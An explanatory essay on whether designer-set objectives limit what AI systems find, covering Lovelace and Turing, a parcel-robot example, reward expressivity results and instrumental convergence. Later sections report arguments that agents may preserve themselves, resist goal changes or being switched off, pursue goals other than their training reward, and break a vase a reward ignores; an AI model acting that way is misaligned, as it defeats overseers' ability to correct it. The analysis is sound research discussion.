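# Do goals set by human designers limit what an AI system can find?

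## What does it mean to say that a goal limits a machine?

Engineers build most artificial intelligence (AI) systems around a goal that a person has chosen. A program that learns chess usually gets one point for a win, loses one for a defeat and gets nothing for a draw. A robot that learns to walk may earn a reward at each moment in proportion to its forward motion. Each system tries out ways of behaving and comes to favour those that score well, without the engineer writing down the moves. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the reward is the only statement of the goal, so anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the reward has no effect on what the system learns.

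People have long suspected that when a person sets a machine's goal, the machine can do no more than that person asked for, and perhaps no more than that person could have imagined. Whether they are right matters to anyone who hopes that AI will make discoveries. It matters as much to anyone who worries about accidents, because a machine that could never depart from what its designers had in mind would be easy to trust.

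### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The suspicion is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published her translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In *Notes by the Translator*, her long commentary on the memoir, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis, she added, but not anticipate its results.

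The rest of the notes show that this limit requires someone to know the series of operations, but not the answer. Lovelace's example was the motion of the Moon, for which astronomers had published rival calculations of some 295 coefficients. Only 101 agreed exactly, and in fourteen cases the astronomers differed even on whether the number was positive or negative. The engine would eliminate such errors. Lovelace also allowed that someone might make up a formula, run it on the engine and get results that nobody had thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

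A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as one of nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. The physicist Douglas Hartree had quoted it the year before, adding that it did not rule out a machine that could learn, and Turing agreed. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, places the paper within a wider dispute in England about minds and computers, which included two seminars at Manchester University in late 1949.

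In part of his reply, Turing considered what he thought was a better version of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He disagreed because machines often surprised him. He did his own calculations in a hurry, made assumptions about the equipment and forgot them, and then got a result he didn't expect. He thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, which is to suppose that a person who grasps a fact immediately sees all its consequences, when even the person who lays down the premises may have no idea where they lead.

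In the rest of the reply, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He pointed out that the teacher would often know very little about what went on inside the pupil. Gonçalves sees this as a break in Turing's thinking, because the universal machine of his 1936 paper worked from a fixed table of instructions for each task, whereas the machine of 1950 could change its logical structure through experience. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". He illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. A person can set the puzzle without knowing that the answer is 81.

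Surprise is a weak test because it depends on the observer as much as on the machine. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to devise a firmer one in 2001, the Lovelace Test. As *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) describes it, a machine passes only if it produces its output by a process it can repeat, not by a hardware fluke, and if neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. The test may be too strict to be useful. According to the same paper, even learning systems fail it, because one can work back to the data the system would have needed.

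Critics still make this complaint. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds to the objection that language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, only replicate patterns. It defends using them to find themes in qualitative research material and replies, much as Turing did, that researchers who use the models are often surprised by what the models can identify. But human researchers had also identified the surprising themes, so finding them is better evidence of competence than of originality.

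Lovelace's objection also concerned an engine that needed someone who knew the operations. Much of modern AI works like Turing's learner, which needs a criterion and a way to search. Anyone who wants to press the objection today therefore has to apply it to the goal rather than the steps, as the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in effect did when he asked whether a chess machine could outplay its designer.

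### A robot with a parcel

The restated objection is easier to examine in a toy case. A robot must carry a parcel to a shelf in the next room. It can leave through a near door, a far door or a window with a vase on the sill.

| Route | Steps to leave the room | Steps from there to the shelf | Total | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 12 | 15 | intact |
| Far door | 5 | 6 | 11 | intact |
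| Window | 2 | 4 | 6 | broken |

Both parts of the example appear in earlier papers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a maze in which a robot has to get from one room to a goal in the next, and the nearer of two doors can be the wrong one to take. The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who predicted that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its way.

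The objective is the rule by which somebody or something scores the robot's behaviour. Suppose the designer deducts one point for every step until the parcel arrives. The window route then scores −6, the far door −11 and the near door −15, and the vase does not enter into it. (If the designer does care about the vase, the step count is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the designer is really after.)

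A strategy, or policy in reinforcement learning, is a complete way of behaving from the first step to the last. Taking the far door and walking on to the shelf is one strategy. The search space is the set of all strategies that the search could in principle produce. A real robot's search space is huge, since the robot can also walk in circles or stand still, but the three routes are enough for most purposes. Which strategies the space includes matters more than how many. If the engineers gave the robot no way to climb, the window route is outside the search space, and changing the objective won't add it.

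An optimiser is a process that searches among strategies for ones that score well. It might be a program that tries each route once and keeps the best, or a learning algorithm that adjusts the robot's controls over thousands of attempts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the word more strictly, for a system that searches internally and contains an explicit representation of its objective. In their sense, something can get good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the searching. Likewise, if the robot merely repeats a route it learned in training, only the training process is an optimiser, but if it compares routes and plans for itself, the robot is one too.

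An evaluator must also apply the objective to each result. It could be a step counter, a person who marks the results, or a second AI model that has learned to predict that person's marks.

The remaining two terms describe the system rather than the scoring. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal because it serves another goal. For a robot that plans its own deliveries, the final goal might be to get the parcel to the shelf, and a sub-goal might be to reach the far door, which the robot would drop if someone locked the door.

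### Four claims in one

In its strongest form, the restated objection is that whoever sets the goal determines in advance what the machine can do. A decent argument for this is that once the designer decides to deduct a point per step, the layout of the rooms determines which route is best. The robot may need a thousand attempts to find the window, but those attempts only reveal a ranking that the scoring rule already implied, and a cleverer robot would find the same window sooner. Similarly, 81 was the answer to Turing's puzzle before anyone looked for it. On this view, everything an optimiser discovers is a consequence of the designer's choice.

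The trouble is that the argument starts from how strategies rank and arrives at what the machine can do. At least four different limits hide in that step:

- The goal limits what counts as success. Some of the strategies open to the machine meet the objective better than others, and nothing outside the objective makes any difference to that.
- The goal limits what the search reaches. Because of the objective, the optimiser never arrives at certain strategies, although they lie inside the search space.
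- The goal limits how well anyone can judge the results. The evaluator that comes with the goal cannot recognise the merit of certain results, or their faults.
- The goal limits what the system can come to want. Whatever the system ends up pursuing for its own sake is the objective that its designer gave it. ("Want" is shorthand here for having a final goal, and implies no feelings.)

Engineers already distinguish some of these claims when they look for the cause of an accident. Amodei and colleagues describe three kinds of cause. In the first, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has the right objective, or at least a way of checking results against it, but finds it impractical to consult often. In the third, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, because the training data were poor or the model could not express the right behaviour. These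 causes correspond loosely to the claims about success, judging and search.

Hubinger and colleagues clarify the claim about wanting by distinguishing what a system is *optimised* to do from what it optimises *for*. In their example, an agent learns to find its way through mazes, scoring 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same scores in all those mazes, so the scores provide no reason to prefer one rule to the other. If the agent were then moved to a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it might head for either. This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was scored on.

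Each of the four claims can be true of the parcel robot while the other three are false. The cases that show this are contrived. They establish that the claims are logically separate, but not how often some are true and others false in practice. The first three cases use the idea of the red doors. A red mark hangs on whichever opening the robot learns to use, and the robot leaves training with red marks as its final goal. The claim about wanting is then false in all three cases, though the robot keeps delivering parcels as before.

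The objective counts only steps, so a six-step route beats one of eleven, which beats one of fifteen, and breaking the vase doesn't affect the score. The objective alone therefore decides what counts as success. But it impairs neither the search nor the scoring, since the optimiser tries all three routes, including the one through the window, and a counter scores each correctly.

If the objective gives a single point for delivery instead of counting steps, all three routes earn the point, so the objective rules out nothing in this search space. But if the optimiser also stops as soon as it has full marks, it tries the near door, earns the point and never reaches the eleven-step route or the six-step one. A sensor under the shelf would have registered the parcel by any route, but the all-or-nothing objective and the stopping rule together ended the search early.

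An example of the claim about judging keeps the single point for delivery and lets the optimiser try every route, but replaces the sensor with a person. The person watches the two doors and cannot see the window or the shelf. The robot climbs through the window and delivers the parcel. It has met the objective, but the person saw nothing pass and records a failure. Every route met the objective and the search reached the window, so only the judging fell short. In a longer run, the person's blind spot would also limit the search, because an optimiser that keeps getting zero for the window will soon stop trying it.

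The last case uses a different kind of robot. The red marks are gone, and the engineers have written delivery into a planning program as the robot's only final goal, which it cannot change. The robot cannot acquire another final goal, so reaching a door will only ever be a sub-goal. The sensor is back under the shelf and registers the parcel however it arrives, so all three routes still earn the point, and the planner considers all of them. The robot may therefore still leave by the window, a route its engineers may never have considered, even though its final goal is completely fixed.

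## What does a stated objective rule out?

When the parcel robot loses a point for every step, the objective rules out the near door as the answer, but the optimiser still has to consider that route and count its steps before rejecting it.

If the engineers had left the near door off the robot's map, the optimiser would never have examined it. Someone who watched only the finished robot could not tell whether the door was on the map, because the robot would leave by the window either way. But if the window and the far door both jammed, a robot planning with the full map would use the near door, while one with the incomplete map would be stuck.

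Leaving strategies out can never raise the best score available. Suppose T is a part of the search space S. Whichever strategy scores best in T also belongs to S, so S contains something at least as good:

best score in T ≤ best score in S

The robot's best score is −6 if it can take any route and −11 if the engineers require it to use a door. Banning only the near door leaves the best score at −6, because the best route goes through the window.

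The inequality holds for any objective and any search space, but it concerns the best strategy that exists, which a search with limited time may not find. A smaller space is often easier to search, which is one reason designers prescribe sub-goals. The inequality also compares strategies only by the stated score, so a designer who cares about the vase may prefer the 11-step route.

### Measuring how much an objective excludes

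Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible strategies and 8 of them satisfy the objective. The objective narrows the field by a factor of 128, which is the same as halving it seven times. Each halving is one bit, so the objective supplies log₂(1024/8) = 7 bits of selection.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a count of this kind for the outcomes that an agent brings about. His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and compares that number with the total. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the agent scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

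An objective that rules out seven bits' worth of strategies as answers may still let an optimiser consider all of them. An optimiser that draws strategies at random from the 1,024, putting each one back, needs 128 draws on average to find one that satisfies the objective, so it examines and rejects an average of 127 first.

The number of bits also depends on what counts as a strategy. If the engineers add 1,024 useless ways of walking in circles, the same objective with the same eight solutions supplies 8 bits instead of 7. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that the measure indicates how hard a solution would be to find, not how good it is. A machine might find an extremely rare solution that is barely better than an ordinary one.

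### Every strategy is the best one for some reward

For any strategy, someone could write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does, that makes the strategy optimal. This is a possible reply to the pessimist, because it means that no strategy is ruled out by every goal. There are two easy ways to show this, but neither helps a designer much.

One way to make a given strategy optimal is to give the same reward for everything, so that all strategies tie for the best score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward trivial when all the strategies under consideration tie in this way. The other way is to reward imitation. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a reward of +1 whenever the system takes the action that the desired strategy would take, and −1 otherwise. A designer could make the robot's 15-step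 route optimal like this, but only by already knowing the route, so the optimiser would have nothing left to discover.

Useful objectives lie between these extremes. Here are three for the parcel robot, with the number of bits that each supplies when there are three routes to choose from:

| Objective | Routes that tie for best | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for everything | near door, far door, window | 0 |
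| One point for delivery within 12 steps | far door, window | 0.58 |
| One point lost per step | window | 1.58 |

Many strategies can satisfy a loose objective equally well, so something else determines which one the robot uses. This might be chance or the order in which the optimiser tries them. Loosening an objective therefore allows strategies that the designer never thought of, but the objective doesn't favour them over dull ones.

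A tight objective can do better than this if the designer can state it without knowing the solution. Scoring the robot by its step count selects the window route, and so does rewarding it for imitating that route. Both objectives exclude the same amount, 1.58 bits, but a designer can count steps without ever having noticed the window. The same is true of Turing's digit puzzle. How much an objective excludes is therefore a poor guide to how much its designer needed to know.

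### Goals that a reward cannot express

All this assumes that the designer can state the goal. In reinforcement learning, designers usually state it as a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the current situation and action, not on anything earlier. The system tries to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible on average, usually with later ones multiplied by a discount factor so that they count less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a sum of this kind.

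Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one version, they defined a task as a set of acceptable strategies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable strategies tie for the best score and every other strategy scores less. They proved that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward expresses the task.

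Their simplest interesting example has two situations and two actions, and the task is to use each action exactly once. Imagine that the robot passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let the reward be *a* for turning left at the first junction and *b* for turning right there, and *c* for left and *d* for right at the second. The totals are:

- left then right: *a* + *d* (acceptable)
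- right then left: *b* + *c* (acceptable)
- left twice: *a* + *c* (unacceptable)
- right twice: *b* + *d* (unacceptable)

Left-then-right beats left-then-left only if *d* is greater than *c*, and right-then-left beats right-then-right only if *c* is greater than *d*, so no numbers satisfy both conditions. If the designer makes the two acceptable strategies tie for the best score, the other two must tie with them, because each pair's scores add up to the same total, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Discounting doesn't help, since it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor. For much the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, where any direction is acceptable.

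The robot can still turn left and then right, but the designer has no reward that favours doing so over turning left twice. This is easily fixed. If the robot's record of its situation at the second junction includes which way it turned at the first, the designer can give one point for turning the other way. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends partly on what the engineers count as the current situation.

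To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable strategies for each measurement. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable strategies became less alike. The junctions are therefore not an isolated case. But people don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an engineer would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

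Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine goals that engineers plausibly do have. They require a reward to rank all strategies correctly, not just put the best one first, because an optimiser in a complicated environment will probably never reach the best strategy. They note that the question would be trivial if the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic strategy optimal.

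Some goals combine several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of strategies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, such as when every strategy reaches the required safety level, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express "be as fast as possible, provided safety reaches a certain level" or "make the worse of the two scores as high as possible".

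Another group involves caution. A person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent such caution by assuming that each extra point is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, this cannot be built into a new Markov reward. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order give totals that differ only by a change of scale and a constant, so the gamble would still have the higher average. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how many points one already has, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

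Some instructions concern what the system *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". If the environment is fully known, a designer could work out by hand which states allow a return and reward the system accordingly. But except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, and designers often use learning because they don't know the environment in advance.

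These results restrict designers who use the standard method of stating a goal as a single reward. They don't show that machines cannot pursue such goals, and Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that handle several of them directly.

### When is a reward enough?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

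- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third option is better than a coin toss between B and that same option.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

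If preferences meet these four conditions, a reward that represents them always exists, though it may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward exists only if they also meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and that factor can depend only on the added experience. The added experience can therefore weaken or cancel a preference but not reverse it. In the junction task, an earlier left turn makes a later right turn preferable, while an earlier right turn makes a later left turn preferable. This reversal breaks the fifth condition, which is why giving the robot a memory of its first turn fixes the problem.

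Memory does not help when a goal violates one of the older conditions. Completeness, for example, rules out goals that treat two goods, such as justice and mercy, as impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who relies on a reward has accepted that all the values at stake can be weighed on a single scale. Some designers will readily accept this, but it is a substantial assumption about values that the mathematics does not prove.

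Later work has mostly compared the alternatives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) orders 17 ways of stating objectives by what they can express. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward made up of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic strategies, except in degenerate cases. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that engineers still use a single number because it suits dynamic programming, an efficient way of computing good strategies by working backwards from later steps.

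The junction task shows how a second reward can help. If one reward counts left turns and another counts right turns, the goal can be to score at least one on each, with nothing to maximise. Left-then-right and right-then-left both meet this goal, while turning the same way twice does not.

### Is a goal just another constraint?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that an acceptable course of action has to satisfy a whole set of requirements. People pick out one of them and call it the goal, but he thought the choice was largely arbitrary and that it would often be more accurate to call the whole set the goal.

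An example from Simon's earlier work on administration, which Simonsen reproduces in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, makes this plausible. A park foreman has to divide the work among grass-cutting, planting, road maintenance and cleaning up, guided by standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation. It would be odd to insist that cleanliness was the real goal and appearance merely a constraint on it. Management textbooks often separate goals from constraints anyway, and *Goals and Constraints* describes the usual arrangement, in which a manager maximises one objective function subject to constraints fixed beforehand.

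Whether the split is more than a matter of emphasis depends on whether anything is maximised. Suppose the robot's designer also cares about noise:

| Route | Steps | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Near door | 15 | 0 |
| Far door | 11 | 4 |
| Window | 6 | 8 |

If the robot must arrive within 12 steps and make no more than 4 units of noise, only the far door meets both requirements. This is true whichever requirement the designer calls the goal. Simon is right about cases like this, where a strategy either meets or fails each requirement.

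Now suppose the robot must be as fast as possible while making no more than 4 units of noise. It still uses the far door. But if somebody cuts a new opening that takes 8 steps and makes 4 units of noise, the robot has a reason to switch, which it would not have if 12 steps were good enough. A threshold does not rank the strategies that meet it, so only an open-ended objective, such as maximising speed, favours a strategy better than any the designer thought to require.

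A designer might try to make the constraint part of the goal by subtracting points for noise. For these three routes, a 6-point penalty on the window is enough, because the window then scores −12 and loses to the far door at −11. But a good enough strategy can still win despite the penalty. If the robot found a way through the window in 3 steps, it would score −9 after the penalty and win. The constraint would rule out the window however short the route was.

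Bowling and colleagues give a deeper reason why some constraints cannot be treated this way. Suppose the robot's limit of 4 units applies to average noise over many runs. The far door meets the limit and the window does not, so the far door is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and uses the near door on heads. If it uses the far door on tails, it averages 13 steps and 2 units of noise. If it uses the window on tails, it averages 10.5 steps and exactly 4 units of noise. Both options meet the limit and the one with the window is faster, so the preference reverses. This breaks the independence condition, and no single reward maximised on average can reproduce such a ranking, even if the robot has a perfect memory.

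*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the argument to animals. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise, and the paper concludes that no single reward maximised on average can represent such a goal. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the reversal depends on averaging a bad run with a good one, and warm days cannot make up for an animal's death from cold. The paper also accepts that having several drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, since a fixed rule can combine them into one number.

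Simon's account leaves room for another difference between requirements, since people use some to think up possible actions and others only to check the actions they have thought of. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) treats the set of available alternatives as one of the constraints within which a rational agent has to work. The engineers could therefore apply "no climbing" as a check, so that the robot's optimiser examines the window and rejects it, or they could build a robot that cannot climb. The rule would be the same in both designs, but only the robot that can climb could use the window if its designer later dropped the rule.

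## How do sub-goals follow from a goal?

The parcel robot's designer asks for a delivery and doesn't mention leaving the room. But the shelf is next door, so a robot that plans will adopt leaving the room as a goal, even though nobody gave it that goal. People acquire goals in the same way, and philosophers analysed this long before anyone built a planning machine.

### Chains of means and ends

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with a chain of goals. Craftsmen make bridles for the sake of riding, and soldiers ride for the sake of strategy, which aims at victory. He ranks the later ends above the earlier ones because people pursue the earlier for the sake of the later. He argues that the chain must stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, it would go on forever and their desires would be empty.

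At most, this shows that each chain of sub-goals ends in a final goal, not that all chains end in the same one. A person or a machine could have several unrelated final goals.

Aristotle also held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. The American philosopher John Dewey thought this treated ends as far too fixed. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that ends are working plans, which people revise as they try the means and learn what those require. He borrowed an example from a comic essay by Charles Lamb, in which villagers first taste roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then keep burning down houses to get more. Their mistake is to value the meal without regard to what it takes to produce it.

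This fits people well because they have many final goals at once. The villagers could work out that pork wasn't worth losing their homes because they also wanted somewhere to live. A robot whose only final goal is delivery can drop any sub-goal that turns out badly, but without another final goal, it can't judge that the delivery itself isn't worth making.

How much a goal dictates depends on how the sub-goal serves it:

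- A sub-goal is necessary if every successful strategy achieves it. The parcel robot has to leave the room.
- A sub-goal is sufficient if achieving it guarantees the goal. The robot could hand the parcel to a second robot that never fails to deliver.
- A sub-goal is merely helpful if it makes success likelier or cheaper. The robot might charge its battery first, although the battery would probably have lasted.

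Someone who knows the goal and the layout of the rooms can predict the necessary sub-goals. Sub-goals that are merely helpful are harder to predict because their value depends on the alternatives. For example, reaching the far door is a good sub-goal when the window is shut but a poor one when the window is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses how reasons for an end "transmit" to reasons for the means. When a much better means is available, the robot may have very little reason to use one that is merely helpful.

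### Working backwards from the goal

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, the same Simon who doubted the distinction between goals and constraints, wrote a program that produced its own sub-goals. They called it the General Problem Solver. Its main method, means-ends analysis, goes round a loop:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference between them.
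2. Choose an operator, meaning an available action, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, make them the next sub-goal and return to step 1. Otherwise apply the operator, and compare again.

Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car reduces. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the sub-goal. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent needs to contact the shop, which makes the telephone important for getting the child to school.

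For the parcel robot, the first difference is that the parcel is in the wrong room. Carrying it through a door would reduce that difference, but the robot must first be at the door, holding the parcel. If it is by its charger with empty hands, it has to fetch the parcel and then walk to the door. The designer supplied the goal and the operators, while these two sub-goals came from comparing them with the robot's starting situation. If the robot had started at the door with the parcel, it would have had neither sub-goal.

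The method also depends on its designer because the program looked up which operators reduce which differences in a table that people normally wrote. If the table doesn't list climbing as a way to change rooms, the program will never make reaching the window a sub-goal, however well that route would score. This limit comes from what the designer knew about ways to reach a goal, not from the choice of goal.

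### Sub-goals that undo each other

Working on one sub-goal at a time can fail even when every sub-goal is necessary. Planning researchers illustrate this with the Sussman anomaly, a problem about three toy blocks that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s.

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. An obvious approach is to achieve "A on B" and "B on C" one after the other, going back to repair whichever one comes undone:

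| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Mixing the two | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

If the planner starts with "A on B", it must take A off again to free B. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to remove both to free A. With a rule against undoing finished work, the planner gets stuck whichever sub-goal it starts with.

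The three-move plan starts on "A on B" by moving C out of the way, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B. Any plan that completes one sub-goal before starting the other takes more moves. Later planners, such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975), handled such problems by leaving the order of the steps open until they had checked for conflicts.

Breaking a goal into parts therefore loses information. The planner needs to get A onto B in a way that also leaves B on C, but the sub-goal "A on B" omits the second condition. A designer who gives a machine a list of sub-goals can lose the same information without noticing.

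### Sub-goals that many goals share

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", whatever their designers had built them to do, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some sub-goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

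Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to stay around in many situations, because it can do more for that goal later if it still exists. He doesn't assume that the agent fears death or values its own existence. An agent is also more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them tomorrow, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Bostrom restricts this to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns more. Others dispute even the restricted version. For example, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

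Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The agent in his argument would likewise seek resources or better technology because they help it achieve its other aims.

If the thesis is right, the choice of goal restricts behaviour less than one might expect. Two designers could give their machines entirely different, harmless goals, and both machines could still resist being switched off, even though neither designer asked for that.

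The thesis is also vague about what it means for a sub-goal to raise the chances of success, which it can do only in comparison with an alternative. Taking the near door raises the parcel robot's chances if the alternative is standing still, but lowers them if the alternative is taking the far door. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

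### Counting the options

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explains the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only three endings, and that a goal gives them the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible goals:

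| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Staying alive is best under four of the six goals, although none of them rewards survival itself. Going right leaves more endings within reach, so the highest-valued ending is more often on that side. With nine fruits instead of two, and a different value for each of the ten endings, going right would be best for nine-tenths of the possible orderings.

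The 2021 paper proves results of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves indefinitely through a finite set of situations and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The agent sees its whole situation and acts optimally. The paper measures the power of a situation by the best score the agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. It shows that, in certain environments, most reward functions have an optimal strategy that seeks power in this sense, by staying alive or keeping options open.

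Here, "most" means that when any reward function's values are shuffled among the situations in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the option-rich choice as favour the other one. Each reward function counts equally, regardless of how often people would choose it.

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally and required only that its decision procedure be *retargetable*. Suppose each setting of the procedure that sends Pac-Man to the ghost can be rearranged in *n* ways to send him to a fruit instead, and no two of these rearrangements, even of different settings, produce the same new setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings send him to a fruit as to the ghost. In the table, *n* is 2. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

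This is more general, but it also makes the word "seek" harder to justify. A Pac-Man that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three and satisfies the theorem despite having no goal. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, if an agent has five possible first actions and takes the one with the highest immediate reward, the shuffled rewards favour the four actions other than "down" by at least four to one. Nobody would call avoiding "down" seeking power. The theorem describes a tendency in behaviour, which may or may not come from a sub-goal.

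The count also depends on which endings are treated as separate. If the game distinguished death by a red, a pink and a blue ghost, there would be three endings on the left and two on the right, and the count would favour dying. The number of bits in an objective likewise depended on what counted as a strategy. Designers also choose goals deliberately, rather than by shuffling values. Someone programming a Pac-Man player will normally reward it for eating fruit, so the two goals in the table that favour the ghost hardly matter, and neither does the ratio. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that the reward function used in training need not describe the resulting agent's goal.

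### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

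To study what agents are likely to pursue, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. He assumes that no outcome is likelier to please her than any other, that her liking for each outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that how much she likes some outcomes is independent of how much she likes the rest. He also lets her care about how she reaches an outcome. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike interrupting the calculation to conquer the world.

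Under these assumptions, if Sia has to make a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her enormous resources. With three or more acts, she can be more likely to choose some than others. If her desires also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with uncertain results averages over good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the best or worst option. But with *n* acts, the probability that she chooses any given act is still at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

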